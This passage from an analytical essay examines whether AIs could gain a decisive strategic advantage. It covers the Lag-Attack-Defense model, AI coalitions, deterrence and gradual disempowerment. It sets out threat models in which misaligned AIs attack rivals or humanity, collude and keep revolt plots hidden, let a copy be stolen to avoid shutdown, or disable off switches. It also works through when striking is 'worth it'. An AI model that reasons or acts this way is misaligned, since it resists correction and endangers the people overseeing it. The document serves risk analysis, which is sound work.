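Deterrence is more plausible because nobody can hide today's largest data centres, which use as much electricity as a city, and because a government can sabotage them covertly without admitting it. I think the proposal works best in a takeoff that lasts years and depends on new construction, and worst in one that better software produces on existing machines in a few weeks. Bostrom's argument also most favours a single winner in the faster case.

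Sabotage can also help the leader. Kokotajlo expected the first project with superintelligence to look for ways to slow its rivals, through weapons or political manoeuvres, so that it would never have to share power with them. Davidson thought lasting sabotage was the strongest reason to expect that one company could pull away, because suppliers could no longer wait a few months and deal with the runner-up. As with nuclear deterrence, a rival can deter the leader only if its ability to strike would survive the leader's first move.

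### Companies and states

A company is easier to coordinate than a country. It can decide not to make a sale that would help its rivals, whereas a government has to stop many separate firms from doing so. A company can also keep secrets among fewer people. But it has no army, cannot tax anyone, and begins with a tiny share of the world's resources. A commenter on Kokotajlo's first post noted that comparisons between great powers don't explain how a small project could grow to that size. A project with a billion dollars a year would have to double about 17 times to equal the rest of the world.

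*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* estimates what it would take for a company to do this. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital than everyone else combined. The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. If a company acquired $1 trillion of capital and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months.

Davidson later thought it more realistic to assume a six-month lead and $250 billion in starting capital. If that capital doubled every month, it would reach only $16 trillion by the end of the lead. To pass $400 trillion, it would have to double about every 17 days. He still thought a company would probably not succeed, though he found success more plausible than he had at first. The calculation depends on suppliers cooperating and no government stepping in. A company like ASML, which makes the machines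 that produce the most advanced chips, could demand a large share of the profits or wait for the runner-up to make a better offer.

KatjaGrace reports Bostrom's view that large powers would want to monitor or control the leading projects if they saw an intelligence explosion coming. They might fail to notice, for instance if companies and academics resisted the idea that their work was dangerous. A small project that had been secret from the start would also be hard to find, though this is less of a concern while the most capable AI needs enormous data centres. One reader of KatjaGrace's guide observed that a government can take over the most successful project more easily than it can ban all of them, which creates a bad incentive for governments to race.

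States also have assets, such as nuclear arsenals, that can make a modest AI decisive. Another commenter on Kokotajlo's post imagined a program that was not superintelligent but could plan a nuclear war far better than any general. Many companies could write such a program, but only a country with a large nuclear arsenal could use it. The first such country to get the program might briefly have a DSA over the others, although it could confirm this only by risking a first strike.

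For these reasons, a state or an alliance of states is more likely than a company to gain a DSA. A company's best chance would come in the months before its government understood what the company had. If the government then took over the project, it would have the company's technical lead as well as an army and the power to tax. But it would also depend on the company's staff and on AIs they had trained. Bostrom distinguishes the people who work on a project from those who control it, and after such a takeover the AIs might still obey only a few engineers.

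## A model of lag, attack and defence between two AIs

Bostrom compares the length of a takeoff with the size of a lead, but leaves out how long an attack takes and whether the rival could protect itself in time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the philosophers who think several superintelligences would be safer for humans than one, include both factors in their Lag-Attack-Defense model. Their paper is a draft on which they invite feedback. The Center for AI Safety's profile *Cameron Kirk-Giannini* lists it without a journal, although it names the journal that published their companion paper.

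### Four lengths of time

The model is about AGIs that plan strategically, seek power and can improve themselves. In the model, a takeoff begins when an AGI comes into existence and ends when it is pursuing its goals autonomously and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. This might happen well before the AGI is superintelligent. An attack is any action by an AGI that permanently disempowers another actor, unless that actor has mounted a defence.

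The model has four quantities, all measured in time:

- Takeoff time (TT) is how long a takeoff lasts, and is the same for both AIs.
- Lag time (LT) is the time between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AI needs after its takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long an AI needs after its takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

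Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader can attack after TT + AT. The follower starts later, so its defence is ready after LT + TT + DT. The outcome is unipolar if the attack comes first:

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

AT < LT + DT

Takeoff time doesn't change which AI wins in this model, because it delays both equally. Suppose the lag is 20 days, an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 15. If takeoff lasts 10 days, the leader attacks on day 40, but the follower's defence wouldn't be ready until day 45. If takeoff lasts 1,000 days, the attack comes on day 1,030 and the defence would be ready on day 1,035. The leader wins by five days in both cases.

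Bostrom thought that the shape of the takeoff mattered too. In his example, a takeoff lasts a year, with nine slow months before crossover and three fast ones after it. A leader six months ahead becomes a strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches crossover, which Bostrom thought would give it a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, the shape of the takeoff makes no difference unless it changes one of the three remaining times. It easily could, since Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect AIs that are very advanced at the end of their takeoff to attack and defend more quickly.

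Under this formula, a follower that can defend itself as fast as the leader can attack still loses, because it starts later. In the example above, the follower would have to finish its defence in less than 10 days to survive a 30-day attack.

The simple model depends on eight assumptions.

| Assumption | What it means |
|---|---|
| Fixed roles | The leader either attacks or pursues other goals, and the follower either defends itself or pursues other goals |
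| Automatic behaviour | The leader attacks as soon as it can, and the follower defends itself as soon as it can |
| Positional awareness | Both AIs know which of them started first |
| Two agents | There are no other AGIs |
| Deterministic outcomes | An attack succeeds if the target has not completed a defence, and fails if it has |
| One-shot structure | There is only one round of actions |
| Private deliberation | Each AI chooses without knowing what the other has chosen |
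| Rationality of conflict | The AIs cannot avoid conflict by bargaining |

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein drop the first four in later versions of the model. They discuss the other four only briefly.

### Six possible orders

Nobody knows how long the lag, an attack or a defence would last, but their order may be easier to guess. If a defence takes longer than an attack, the leader wins even without a lag. If the lag is longer than an attack, the leader also wins, because it strikes before the follower has finished its takeoff. If the attack takes longest, the order doesn't settle the result, because the leader wins only if the lag and the defence together last longer than the attack. With a 10-day attack, for example, the leader wins if the lag is 6 days and the defence takes 5, but not if the lag is 4 days and the defence takes 3.

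Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects the lag to last months, and attacks and defences to take days, with a defence taking about half as long as an attack. This person might assign the following probabilities.

| Order, longest first | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Unipolar |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Unipolar |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Unipolar |
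| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Unipolar |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |

The first four rows add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound on the probability of a unipolar outcome, because some of the remaining 0.08 could be unipolar as well.

Nearly all of the 0.92 comes from the two rows with the longest lags. Leads between today's developers are only weeks long, but that would be enough if an attack took days. It is much less clear that an AI could permanently disable a rival in days.

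The model can also give an exact probability of a unipolar outcome if each of the three times has a probability distribution. *The polarity problem* gives two examples with normal distributions. In the first, the lag averages 60 days, an attack 6 days and a defence 3 days, and a unipolar outcome is almost certain. In the second, the lag averages 15 days, an attack 30 days and a defence 3 days, and the probability of a unipolar outcome is about 0.3 per cent.

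An invented case falls between these two. Let the lag average 15 days, an attack 30 and a defence 12, each with a standard deviation of 3 days, and let the three vary independently. The leader's margin of victory, LT + DT − AT, then has

mean = 15 + 12 − 30 = −3 days

standard deviation = √(3² + 3² + 3²) ≈ 5.2 days

The margin is above zero about 28 per cent of the time. If a defence took 18 days on average instead of 12, the figure would be 72 per cent, so an error of a few days in that estimate can reverse the forecast. The figure also depends on whether attack and defence times vary together. An AI without internet access, for instance, would be slower at both. If anything that lengthened an attack lengthened a defence by the same number of days, the figure would fall from 28 per cent to 16.

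### Whether attacks are quicker than defences

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that defence may well be slower than attack, although it is quicker in their example. They draw on cybersecurity, where an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and both sides find them at random. If each side has found one, the attacker gets through 99 per cent of the time. If each has found 99, the attacker still gets through 99 per cent of the time, since it fails only when both have missed the same flaw. Once both have found all 100, the attacker never gets through. Defence therefore works well only when it is nearly complete, which is why more investment on both sides can eventually favour the defender. Real attackers and defenders would both tend to find the easy flaws first, so the defender would do somewhat better than this.

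AI might also speed up defence more than attack. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that attackers were already fast enough to do great damage when they turned a leaked vulnerability into the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. More speed could help defenders more, by letting them fix a newly discovered weakness before anyone exploits it. According to *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), many steps in an attack are hard to speed up further. Software already scans networks automatically, a phishing email has to wait for a person to open it, and a hard drive encrypts at the same speed whether a human or an AI gives the command. Both papers are about computer networks like today's, so they are only indirect evidence about a fight between two AGIs, but they weaken the assumption that defence is slower.

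Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest ways to change the times directly. Engineers could give defenders a head start by finding and repairing flaws in an AI before its takeoff ends, perhaps with automated tools. This would also make it harder for a misaligned AI to disempower humans. More projects would probably shorten the lag, though Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that they would bring other dangers.

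The third way is to limit the AIs' resources. In the paper's example, the lag is 51, an attack takes 100 and a defence takes 50, so the leader narrowly wins. If scarcity makes attacks and defences take 50% longer, the attack takes 150, while the follower is ready after 51 + 75 = 126 and survives. This works only because an attack takes longer than a defence in the example. If a defence takes longer, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think likely, slowing both by the same proportion never saves the follower.

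### Letting the AIs choose

In the next version of the model, the leader attacks only if it expects to gain by doing so. Let p be its estimate of the chance of victory, either because its attack would come in time or because the follower would not defend itself. If the leader maximises expected utility, it attacks when

p × U(victory) + (1 − p) × U(failed attack) > U(no attack)

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the leader would value victory far more than not attacking, and not attacking slightly more than a failed attack. Suppose it values these outcomes at 100, 50 and 40 respectively. The leader then attacks if its chance of winning is above 17 per cent. The follower almost always defends itself, because defending has little downside and an undefended AI could lose everything.

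This suggests ways to make the leader more cautious. If a failed attack led to sanctions and a loss of trade, so that it was worth −100, the leader would need a 75 per cent chance of winning. If its designers made it care less about distant or unlimited gains, so that not attacking was worth 90, it would need 83 per cent. Depriving the AIs of information about each other's capabilities would not change these thresholds, but could make the leader less sure of reaching them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that changing what AIs believe and want may be more feasible than changing the times directly. But it still requires shaping an AI's goals reliably, and engineers who could do that might be able to align the AI in the first place.

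If the roles are not fixed, the leader can also defend itself and the follower can also attack. If the leader defends itself, the follower's attack succeeds only if LT + AT < DT. With a 20-day lag and a 30-day attack, the leader's defence would have to take more than 50 days. The follower also risks destruction while it prepares. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the leader will still usually attack, because failing leaves it about as well off as defending itself successfully. But failing leaves it that well off only if the game then ends. In a second round, the leader would have no defence against the rival it had attacked.

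The follower in the Lag-Attack-Defense model is an AI that can do nothing until its own takeoff ends. In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, the followers are countries, which already have weapons and may strike first, like the states in *Superintelligence Strategy* that sabotage a leading project.

### Not knowing who is ahead

An AI that isn't sure it is ahead has less reason to expect its attack to succeed and more reason to fear that another AI will attack first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend making AIs less certain about whether they are ahead.

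Whether uncertainty helps depends on how fast a defence is. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of being ahead and expects its rival to attack. Victory is worth 100, sharing power 50 and destruction 0. The lag is 20 days and an attack takes 30 days.

| | Value of attacking | Value of defending |
|---|---|---|
| A defence takes 5 days | 40 | 50 |
| A defence takes 15 days | 40 | 20 |

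An attack succeeds only if the AI is ahead, so it is worth 40 in both rows. A 5-day defence is ready in time even if the AI is behind, so defending is the better choice. A 15-day defence protects the AI only if it is ahead, so attacking is the better choice, though risky. Uncertainty about who is ahead therefore discourages attacks when defence is quick, but may do little to discourage them in cases like the 0.92 example, where the follower's defence usually comes too late.

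More AIs make a unipolar outcome less likely, because one AI has to defeat all the others and divide its resources among the attacks. If a leader has an 80 per cent chance of defeating each of five rivals, and the results are independent, its chance of defeating them all is 33 per cent. If all five have the same flaw, a single attack might work on all of them, and the leader's chance could stay near 80 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend varied designs for this reason, despite the drawback for alignment.

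### A faster follower

Takeoff time cancels out only if it is the same for both AIs. Suppose an attack takes 20 days, a defence takes 10 days and the lag is 60 days. The leader's takeoff lasts 100 days, but the follower's lasts only 40 because it has better hardware or has copied some of the leader's methods.

| | Follower takes 100 days | Follower takes 40 days |
|---|---|---|
| Leader finishes its takeoff | Day 100 | Day 100 |
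| Follower finishes its takeoff | Day 160 | Day 100 |
| Follower's defence is ready | Day 170 | Day 110 |
| Leader's attack is ready | Day 120 | Day 120 |
| Outcome | Unipolar | Multipolar |

The follower started two months late and still survives. With separate takeoff times for the leader (TT₁) and the follower (TT₂), the condition for a unipolar outcome becomes

AT < LT + DT + (TT₂ − TT₁)

The length of a takeoff then matters roughly as Bostrom expected. If a follower can always complete its takeoff in 60 per cent of the leader's time, it saves 4 days in a 10-day takeoff and 400 days in a 1,000-day one. A leader that starts 60 days ahead still finishes first in the shorter takeoff, but in the longer one the follower finishes first and becomes the potential attacker.

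Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that takeoff times might differ, because aligning an AI could make it slightly less capable than an unaligned one. They prefer a single takeoff time because each extra quantity would need its own estimate. This is a reasonable way to keep the model simple, but it leaves out the follower's best chance of catching up. The omission matters because a careful leader with a careless follower is one of the most important cases for safety.

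### Narrow wins

In the simple model, an attack that is ready at noon destroys a rival whose defence would have been ready that evening. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* argues that an AI would need overwhelming superiority to be sure of success against other agents in the physical world, and that a slight advantage in prediction and response time would not be enough. But it allows that an AI that gained a temporary advantage by luck might make it permanent before the others caught up.

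Economists who study conflict often use a formula that gives each side a probability of winning. If the leader and the follower spend C₁ and C₂ units of computing power on the conflict, the leader's chance might be

C₁ᵐ / (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ)

The larger m is, the more an advantage in computing power raises the chance of winning. Suppose m is 2 and the leader is two months ahead. If the computing power each side can use doubles every month, the leader has four times as much as the follower and a 94 per cent chance of winning. If it doubles every year, the leader has 1.12 times as much and a 56 per cent chance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of the takeoff matters again once outcomes are probabilistic.

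*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* also treats breaches as probabilistic, and finds that a small change in the relative speed of attack and defence greatly changes how many attacks a system can withstand. For illustration, suppose an intruder must pass ten layers of defence and has an even chance of escaping detection at each. It gets through about once in a thousand attempts. If slower detection raises its chance at each layer to two-thirds, it gets through about once in 58. Over a hundred attempts, the chance of at least one breach rises from 9 to 83 per cent. So the simple model is wrong that one day's difference is decisive, but modest differences in speed could still matter a great deal.

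### Bargains

War usually destroys things that both sides want, so rivals can often do better by agreeing how to divide them. Suppose two AIs are competing for resources worth 100, and a war would destroy 20. If the leader has a 70 per cent chance of winning, it can expect 56 from a war and the follower can expect 24. Both would prefer a deal that gave the leader 65 and the follower 35.

The political scientist James Fearon identified two reasons such deals can fail. Each side may have private information and reasons to lie about it, and neither may be able to trust the other to keep its word. In the example, the leader's chance of winning might rise to 95 per cent within a month. It could then expect 76 from a war, so it would want to break a deal that gave it 65. If the follower foresaw this, it might do no better by making a deal than by fighting immediately. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein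 think both problems would affect AGIs, unless designers had given them a basic drive to tell the truth and keep agreements. But they accept that a leader with a lot to gain from trade might keep a bargain, which would favour a multipolar outcome.

Whether secrecy is a good idea also depends on whether the parties can bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein want AIs to know less about each other's capabilities, because they assume that bargains between AIs would fail anyway. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein instead applies a bargaining model to conflict between AI and humans, and recommends measuring AI capabilities better and capping how fast they improve. Keeping AIs ignorant of each other's capabilities could prevent an attack by an AI that would never bargain, but it could also cause an attack by an AI that would otherwise have made a deal.

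Some experimental evidence bears on two of the other assumptions. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) had language models play games in which they could attack each other. When two models knew that the game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in war, and both attacked at once in 65 per cent of the wars, compared with 52 per cent in the basic version. Letting the models communicate reduced the share of wars in which both attacked at once. A one-shot game is the extreme case of a game with a known end, so these assumptions may make conflict look more likely than it would be between AIs that expected to deal with each other indefinitely. But the language models were playing for points, so their behaviour is weak evidence about AIs whose survival is at stake.

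### Partial success and retaliation

A real attack could destroy most of a rival but leave it enough to recover or strike back. Luisa Rodriguez, summarising a podcast discussion of AI and nuclear weapons, reports that a country cannot test a first strike on its real target, and that even a strike that was 95 per cent effective would leave the stakes unchanged. Such a strike would leave 15 of 300 nuclear weapons intact. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 300, an attacker would need a success rate above 99.96 per cent against each weapon, if the results were independent. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly argues that a superintelligence could struggle to disable command systems that are not connected to outside networks.

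An AI without nuclear weapons could threaten retaliation too, for example by hiding copies of itself with instructions to sabotage whoever destroyed the original. Retaliation makes a failed attack much worse than Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume. If victory is worth 100, no attack 50 and a failed attack −1,000, the leader should attack only if its chance of winning is above 95 per cent. The threat deters a leader only if the leader expects to be around for the retaliation, so it would not stop an AI that expected humans to shut it down anyway.

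### What the word "attack" assumes

An attack, by definition, permanently disempowers anyone who has not completed a defence. An AI's takeoff ends only once it can carry out an attack or a defence, and the model gives every AI a finite attack time after that. The model therefore assumes that the leader will be able to disempower an undefended rival, and leaves open only whether it can do so before the rival completes a defence. The leader has something close to a DSA over the follower from the moment its attack is ready until the follower's defence is ready, a period of LT + DT − AT.

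*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* questions this premise, arguing that superintelligence is not obviously a decisive advantage and that dominance depends on the size of the gap. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* criticises a similar assumption in Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal, which seems to require that the United States could either intimidate China into accepting its terms or disarm it and overthrow its government at an acceptable cost.

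The model also leaves out everyone except the AIs. A leader that destroys the only other AGI produces a unipolar outcome in the model, but it may still face governments with armies and control over its electricity. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect superintelligences to shape the future almost exclusively, which would make those governments unimportant. They also say their model poorly fits a conflict between AIs and humans, because humans have no takeoff or lag and disempowering humanity would probably look more like a conventional war. To gain a DSA over the whole world, the leader would have to win that conflict too.

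The model can represent doubt about whether such an attack exists. If an AI has no way to disempower even an undefended rival, its attack time is infinite and the outcome is always multipolar. Someone who accepts the probabilities in the 0.92 example, but sees only a 40 per cent chance that any such attack is possible, would have to lower the bound to 0.4 × 0.92, or about 0.37.

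## Whether a group of AIs could gain a decisive advantage

Rival AIs could join forces against humans. Sotala claims in his chapter that a community of trading AIs could achieve a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) even if no member could achieve one alone, because the community might eventually be able to do everything humans can do.

A group can be strong enough to dominate the world but unable to act together. The world's soldiers could overthrow nearly every government if they all mutinied at once. They rarely try, because they have different loyalties and no mutineer knows how many others will follow. A million AIs might have the same trouble coordinating.

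Sotala's claim therefore holds only if the community can do without humans, its members gain more from one another than from humans, and they act together against human interests.

### Doing without humans

AIs that attacked humanity would have to keep themselves running afterwards. A group would have an advantage over a lone AI in doing this, because its members could specialise. One might run ports, another a power grid and a third a chip factory, and none would need to understand the others' work.

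But the group could fail for lack of a single skill. Suppose AIs can do 99 per cent of the work in the economy, and the other 1 per cent includes replacing the transformers in power stations. The AIs would stop running once the transformers failed, unless they could pay or force people to do this work. This premise may therefore become true only after robots have taken over most physical work, even if AIs surpass humans at every kind of thinking much earlier.

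A group of AIs only as capable as humanity would not have a DSA over it either. The AIs would have to be much more capable than humanity or control things that people can't do without, such as their weapons and electricity. If the AIs grew as fast as Hall imagines, they would go from matching humanity to being twice as capable in about seven months.

### Needing each other more than humans

Hall argues that fast AIs would mostly trade with one another. That would not give them a reason to attack anyone, but they would lose less income by attacking humans. Suppose an AI earns 10 a year from human customers and could seize human property that would bring in 15 a year. If it loses the customers whether or not the attack succeeds, attacking pays only if the chance of success is above 67 per cent. If human customers bring in only 1 a year, a 7 per cent chance is enough. Punishment for a failed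 attack would raise both thresholds.

Trade therefore protects humans best while they still have a lot to sell. The law might not protect them for much longer. Sotala points out that AIs with enough power could change the law, and that people already get tricked into legal deals that go against their interests.

### Acting together

Even AIs that no longer needed humans might never revolt against them. Sotala thinks AIs are most likely to share goals if the same actor created them all. AIs from rival companies would have less in common, and each would have to decide whether joining a revolt was worth the risk.

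Suppose there are 100 AIs, and 60 must join a revolt for it to succeed. Each AI values its present situation at 50. Joining a successful revolt is worth 100, and joining a failed one is worth 0 because humans shut the rebels down. An AI that stays out of a failed revolt keeps its 50. If it stays out of a successful one, what it gets depends on how the winners treat it.

| What the winners do with AIs that stayed out | Value to those AIs | Joining pays if the chance of success is above |
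|---|---|---|
| Share most of the gains with them | 80 | 71% |
| Leave them as they were | 50 | 50% |
| Destroy them | 0 | 33% |

The top row shows Olson's problem again, since each AI would rather let the others take the risk. A group could recruit more easily by threatening to destroy anyone who stayed out, but the threat would work only if the group were already fairly strong.

An AI's estimate of the chance of success depends on what it expects the others to do. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people. One will riot alone, one will join a single rioter, one will join two, and so on up to 99, so everyone ends up rioting. But if the person who would join a single rioter is replaced by someone who needs two, only one person riots. Two populations of AIs with almost the same attitudes to humans could behave just as differently.

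AIs organising a revolt in advance would also have to tell others about it, and any recruit could warn humans to win their trust or harm a competitor. If each of 60 AIs independently had a 2 per cent chance of informing, the plot would stay secret only 30 per cent of the time. If each had a 5 per cent chance, it would stay secret less than 5 per cent of the time. Copies of one model are more dangerous, because if one keeps the secret, the rest may too. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly copies of one model, but they were trying to beat a test and had no wider plan against humans.

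Many AIs could gain a decisive advantage without plotting together if a crisis led them to turn on humans at about the same time. In the second part of his essay "What failure looks like", Paul Christiano imagines that training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence, and that they behave well as long as misbehaviour would get them shut down. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster causes a few automated systems to stop behaving as intended. Their failures make the crisis worse, which causes more systems to fail, until humans can no longer get rid of them.

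AIs that rebelled together and won would still have to share what they gained. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional story about two AIs with this problem. Agent-4, an American AI, expects its developer to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. Deep-1, the Chinese AI that studies the copy, is also misaligned. Each would do best to cooperate for now and betray the other later, so they merge into one organisation of hundreds of thousands of copies, with both AIs embedded throughout the Chinese company's work. The alliance lasts because neither AI can ever seize power alone.

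Interdependence becomes harder to arrange as the group grows. A hundred AIs form 4,950 pairs, and any pair might come into conflict. They could all submit to one powerful enforcer, as citizens do to a government, but they would have to build it first and trust it not to favour anyone. In the AI Futures Project's story, three AIs design such an enforcer, and manufacturing enough special chips to run it takes most of a year. An attempt at an ending without an enforcer ran into problems, and the writer doesn't know whether they reflect something real or his own lack of imagination.

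The AI researcher Andrew Critch assumes much easier bargaining in the "flash economy" scenario. Several AIs become superintelligent within months, and groups of them avoid conflict by agreeing to divide the Earth and the space above it into cone-shaped sectors. AIs that could make and keep such a bargain would have little trouble acting together against humans. But whatever allowed them to trust one another might also let humans make binding agreements with them, if humans were still strong enough to be worth bargaining with.

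### Striking before a rival does

An AI that cannot trust its rivals may decide to act alone, and soon. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of taking over now and would have a 50 per cent chance in a year, but there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival will move first and end its hopes. If it waits, its overall chance is

0.1 × 0.5 = 5 per cent

Acting immediately works twice as well as waiting. Waiting would be better only if the chance of a rival moving first were below 80 per cent.

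By the same reasoning, an AI whose chance of success doubles every year should wait as long as the yearly risk of a rival moving first is below 50 per cent. If its chance grows by only a tenth each year, it should strike once that risk is above about 9 per cent. The AIs that improve most slowly therefore have the most reason to hurry, although they may also be the most likely to fail. These thresholds are the same whether the AI starts with one chance in ten or one in a thousand, as long as it gains nothing by staying peaceful.

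The rival might be the AI's own successor. Developers regularly replace their models, and the next version might have slightly different goals. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AGI that faces possible shutdown and measures its incentive to confront humans. It cites earlier work showing that a standard rational agent will disable its off switch unless uncertainty or some other incentive makes it prefer to allow shutdown. An AI that expects an update to change its goals is in much the same position as one that faces shutdown.

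An AI that would probably fail to take over by force might do better to bargain. By late 2027 in the AI Futures Project's story, two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally, have gained influence over several countries' weapons and helped terrorists make dangerous viruses. They put their chance of taking over at only 10 per cent, and they expect to lose even that as Elara-3, an American AI on humanity's side, improves. They first try to provoke a war between countries. When the United States responds with restraint, they offer Elara-3 a deal in which they get three-quarters of outer space, while Elara-3 and its human allies get the rest and keep the Earth. If conquering everything is worth 100 to the misaligned AIs, a 10 per cent chance of it is worth 10, so they gain far more by using the threat of an attack to get this deal than by attacking.

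Without a deal, the result could look like what Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs". Many organisations build AIs that are misaligned but not yet enormously capable. Each AI reasons that another prototype may be stronger, so it turns on humanity despite knowing that it will probably fail. Society contains the attackers, but some do catastrophic damage first.

Sotala calls this scenario a major strategic advantage (MSA). The attackers can cause a catastrophe but cannot hold on to power, so none of them has a DSA. Suppose 20 such AIs each have a 2 per cent chance of taking over and a 10 per cent chance of killing ten million people. If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one takeover is 33 per cent, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 88 per cent. Both figures are probably too high for attacks spread over months, because people would improve their defences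 after the first few.

Some AIs might rebel without wanting to rule the world. They might only want more freedom of action and the ability to defeat takeover attempts by stronger AIs. They could still do great harm by rebelling.

The fear that makes AIs strike early also makes it harder for them to unite. If a plot takes a year to prepare, each member has that long to worry that another will betray it or outgrow it. Incentives to strike early therefore make scattered attacks more likely and a collective DSA less likely, unless the AIs all fear the same stronger opponent, as Agent-4 and Deep-1 did.

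### Losing control without a revolt

People might also hand over power without any AI trying to take it. Sotala expects that as employers automate to cut costs, the remaining work will need more flexibility than narrow AI has and will make up a growing share of the economy. Each round of automation therefore increases the incentive to build more general AI and give it control.

Militaries have several reasons to reduce human control over weapons. An enemy can jam the link between a drone and its pilot, and a submarine drone has to keep radio silence before and during combat. Air combat is already close to the limits of human reaction times, and operators of some missile defences have only seconds to accept or reject the computer's plan. The American military has planned to move from having a person approve each attack to having a person supervise and step in if something goes wrong. Even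 if every country would prefer to keep people in charge, each might give up human control because it expects its enemies to do so.

Businesses face similar pressure. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million because of a software fault, but financial companies still trust trading programs with enormous sums. A large company might hesitate to let an AI run everything, but a startup could put several AIs in charge of small companies and risk only the money it gave them. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law already allows this, because a person can set up a limited liability company, sign an agreement that it will do whatever an AI decides, and then withdraw. If such companies succeeded, their older competitors would have to follow, and Sotala fears a "race to the bottom of human control".

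In Sotala's "gradual takeover" scenario, companies, governments and individuals hand one function after another to AI until they depend on it. Upgrades give some of the systems general intelligence, and those systems gradually start making all the decisions. People know this is risky, but it is profitable and the AIs are very good at giving them what they want. Sotala considers this another way for AIs to gain a major strategic advantage (MSA). The AIs do not need to plan together while they are gaining power, though they might later use that power against humans.

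The first part of Christiano's "What failure looks like" explains how this could go wrong even if every AI did what its training rewarded. People train AIs on things they can measure. A police department might reward its AI for lowering reported crime, and the AI might do this partly by making crimes harder to report. Other AIs would raise reported life satisfaction or wealth on paper. As AIs became more capable, they would increasingly shape the world to improve these measurements, and people would have less and less influence over anything else, with no single moment at which they lost control.

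In Critch's "production web", companies run by AIs aim to produce as much as possible. They use up things that humans need and machines don't, such as drinking water and eventually oxygen. This could happen without any of the AIs wanting to harm anyone. More generally, according to AI Impacts, competition favours whatever behaviour survives well, even if all the competitors dislike the result, and AI may intensify the competition.

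*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AIs can do all this work more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to serve people. Losing influence over one institution could also weaken people's influence over others. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could use their profits to weaken the laws that protect people. Some oil-funded governments are a rough comparison, since they depend little on taxing their citizens and give them little say.

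Critics reply that people with faithful AIs would foresee gradual disempowerment. Their AIs could warn them, explain which laws to pass and help them organise while they still had votes and property. On this view, gradual disempowerment depends on AIs being misaligned after all, or on a few people taking power from everyone else. But people can foresee a bad outcome and still fail to prevent it. Two countries may continue an arms race even though both know they would be better off without it. Countries did agree to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but cheating on that agreement would not have given any of them a military advantage.

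Humans could therefore lose control even if nobody held a DSA. In the production web, no AI could dominate the others and the AIs never act as a single power, yet people still cannot change course. Bales (2025) also takes seriously a catastrophe in which no single actor dominates the world. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as an existential catastrophe, and such a collapse would not require a dominant actor.

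### Why humans might keep control

Humans could own the companies that AIs run. Suppose these companies begin with 1 per cent of the economy and grow by 20 per cent a year, while other companies grow by 5 per cent. They would make up half the economy after about 34 years. If their shareholders could still replace the AIs, the change would make people richer without taking away their power. But ownership protects people only while courts and police enforce it, so handing those institutions over to AIs matters more than handing over factories.

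AIs with different goals might also keep one another in check. If an AI running a factory polluted the air, an AI journalist would have a reason to report it and an AI working for a regulator would have a reason to act, even if neither cared about humanity in general. Most AIs would also have projects that a revolt could ruin. An AI that manages a pension fund, for example, gains nothing from a military AI's coup and might report the plot. Since companies would introduce these AIs over many years, lawsuits and new rules could correct many mistakes before they spread.

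This is a good reason to doubt that AIs with many different owners and jobs would unite against humans. It is less reassuring once AIs also run the media and the government. The journalist would then have no one left to persuade, and the factory's pollution would depend on what the AIs negotiated among themselves. Human wishes would count only if some powerful AI cared about them.

Legal rights for AIs might make peace more attractive. The legal scholar Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue. An AI without rights might have little to lose by fighting, since humans could shut it down whenever they chose, while an AI with savings and enforceable contracts would put them at risk by going to war. Such rights seem most useful in the early years, when human customers are still valuable. They would also let AIs build up wealth, which could matter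 if trade with humans later became unimportant to them.

Finally, humans might have powerful AIs on their side. According to the AI Futures Project scenario, an aligned AI has two advantages: it does not have to keep up a lie about its goals, and humans will give it more support if they recognise that it is aligned. In the scenario, America's huge computing resources let Elara-3 overtake its rivals. Misaligned AIs, however, can exploit any field in which attack is easier than defence, and they can break laws without asking permission.

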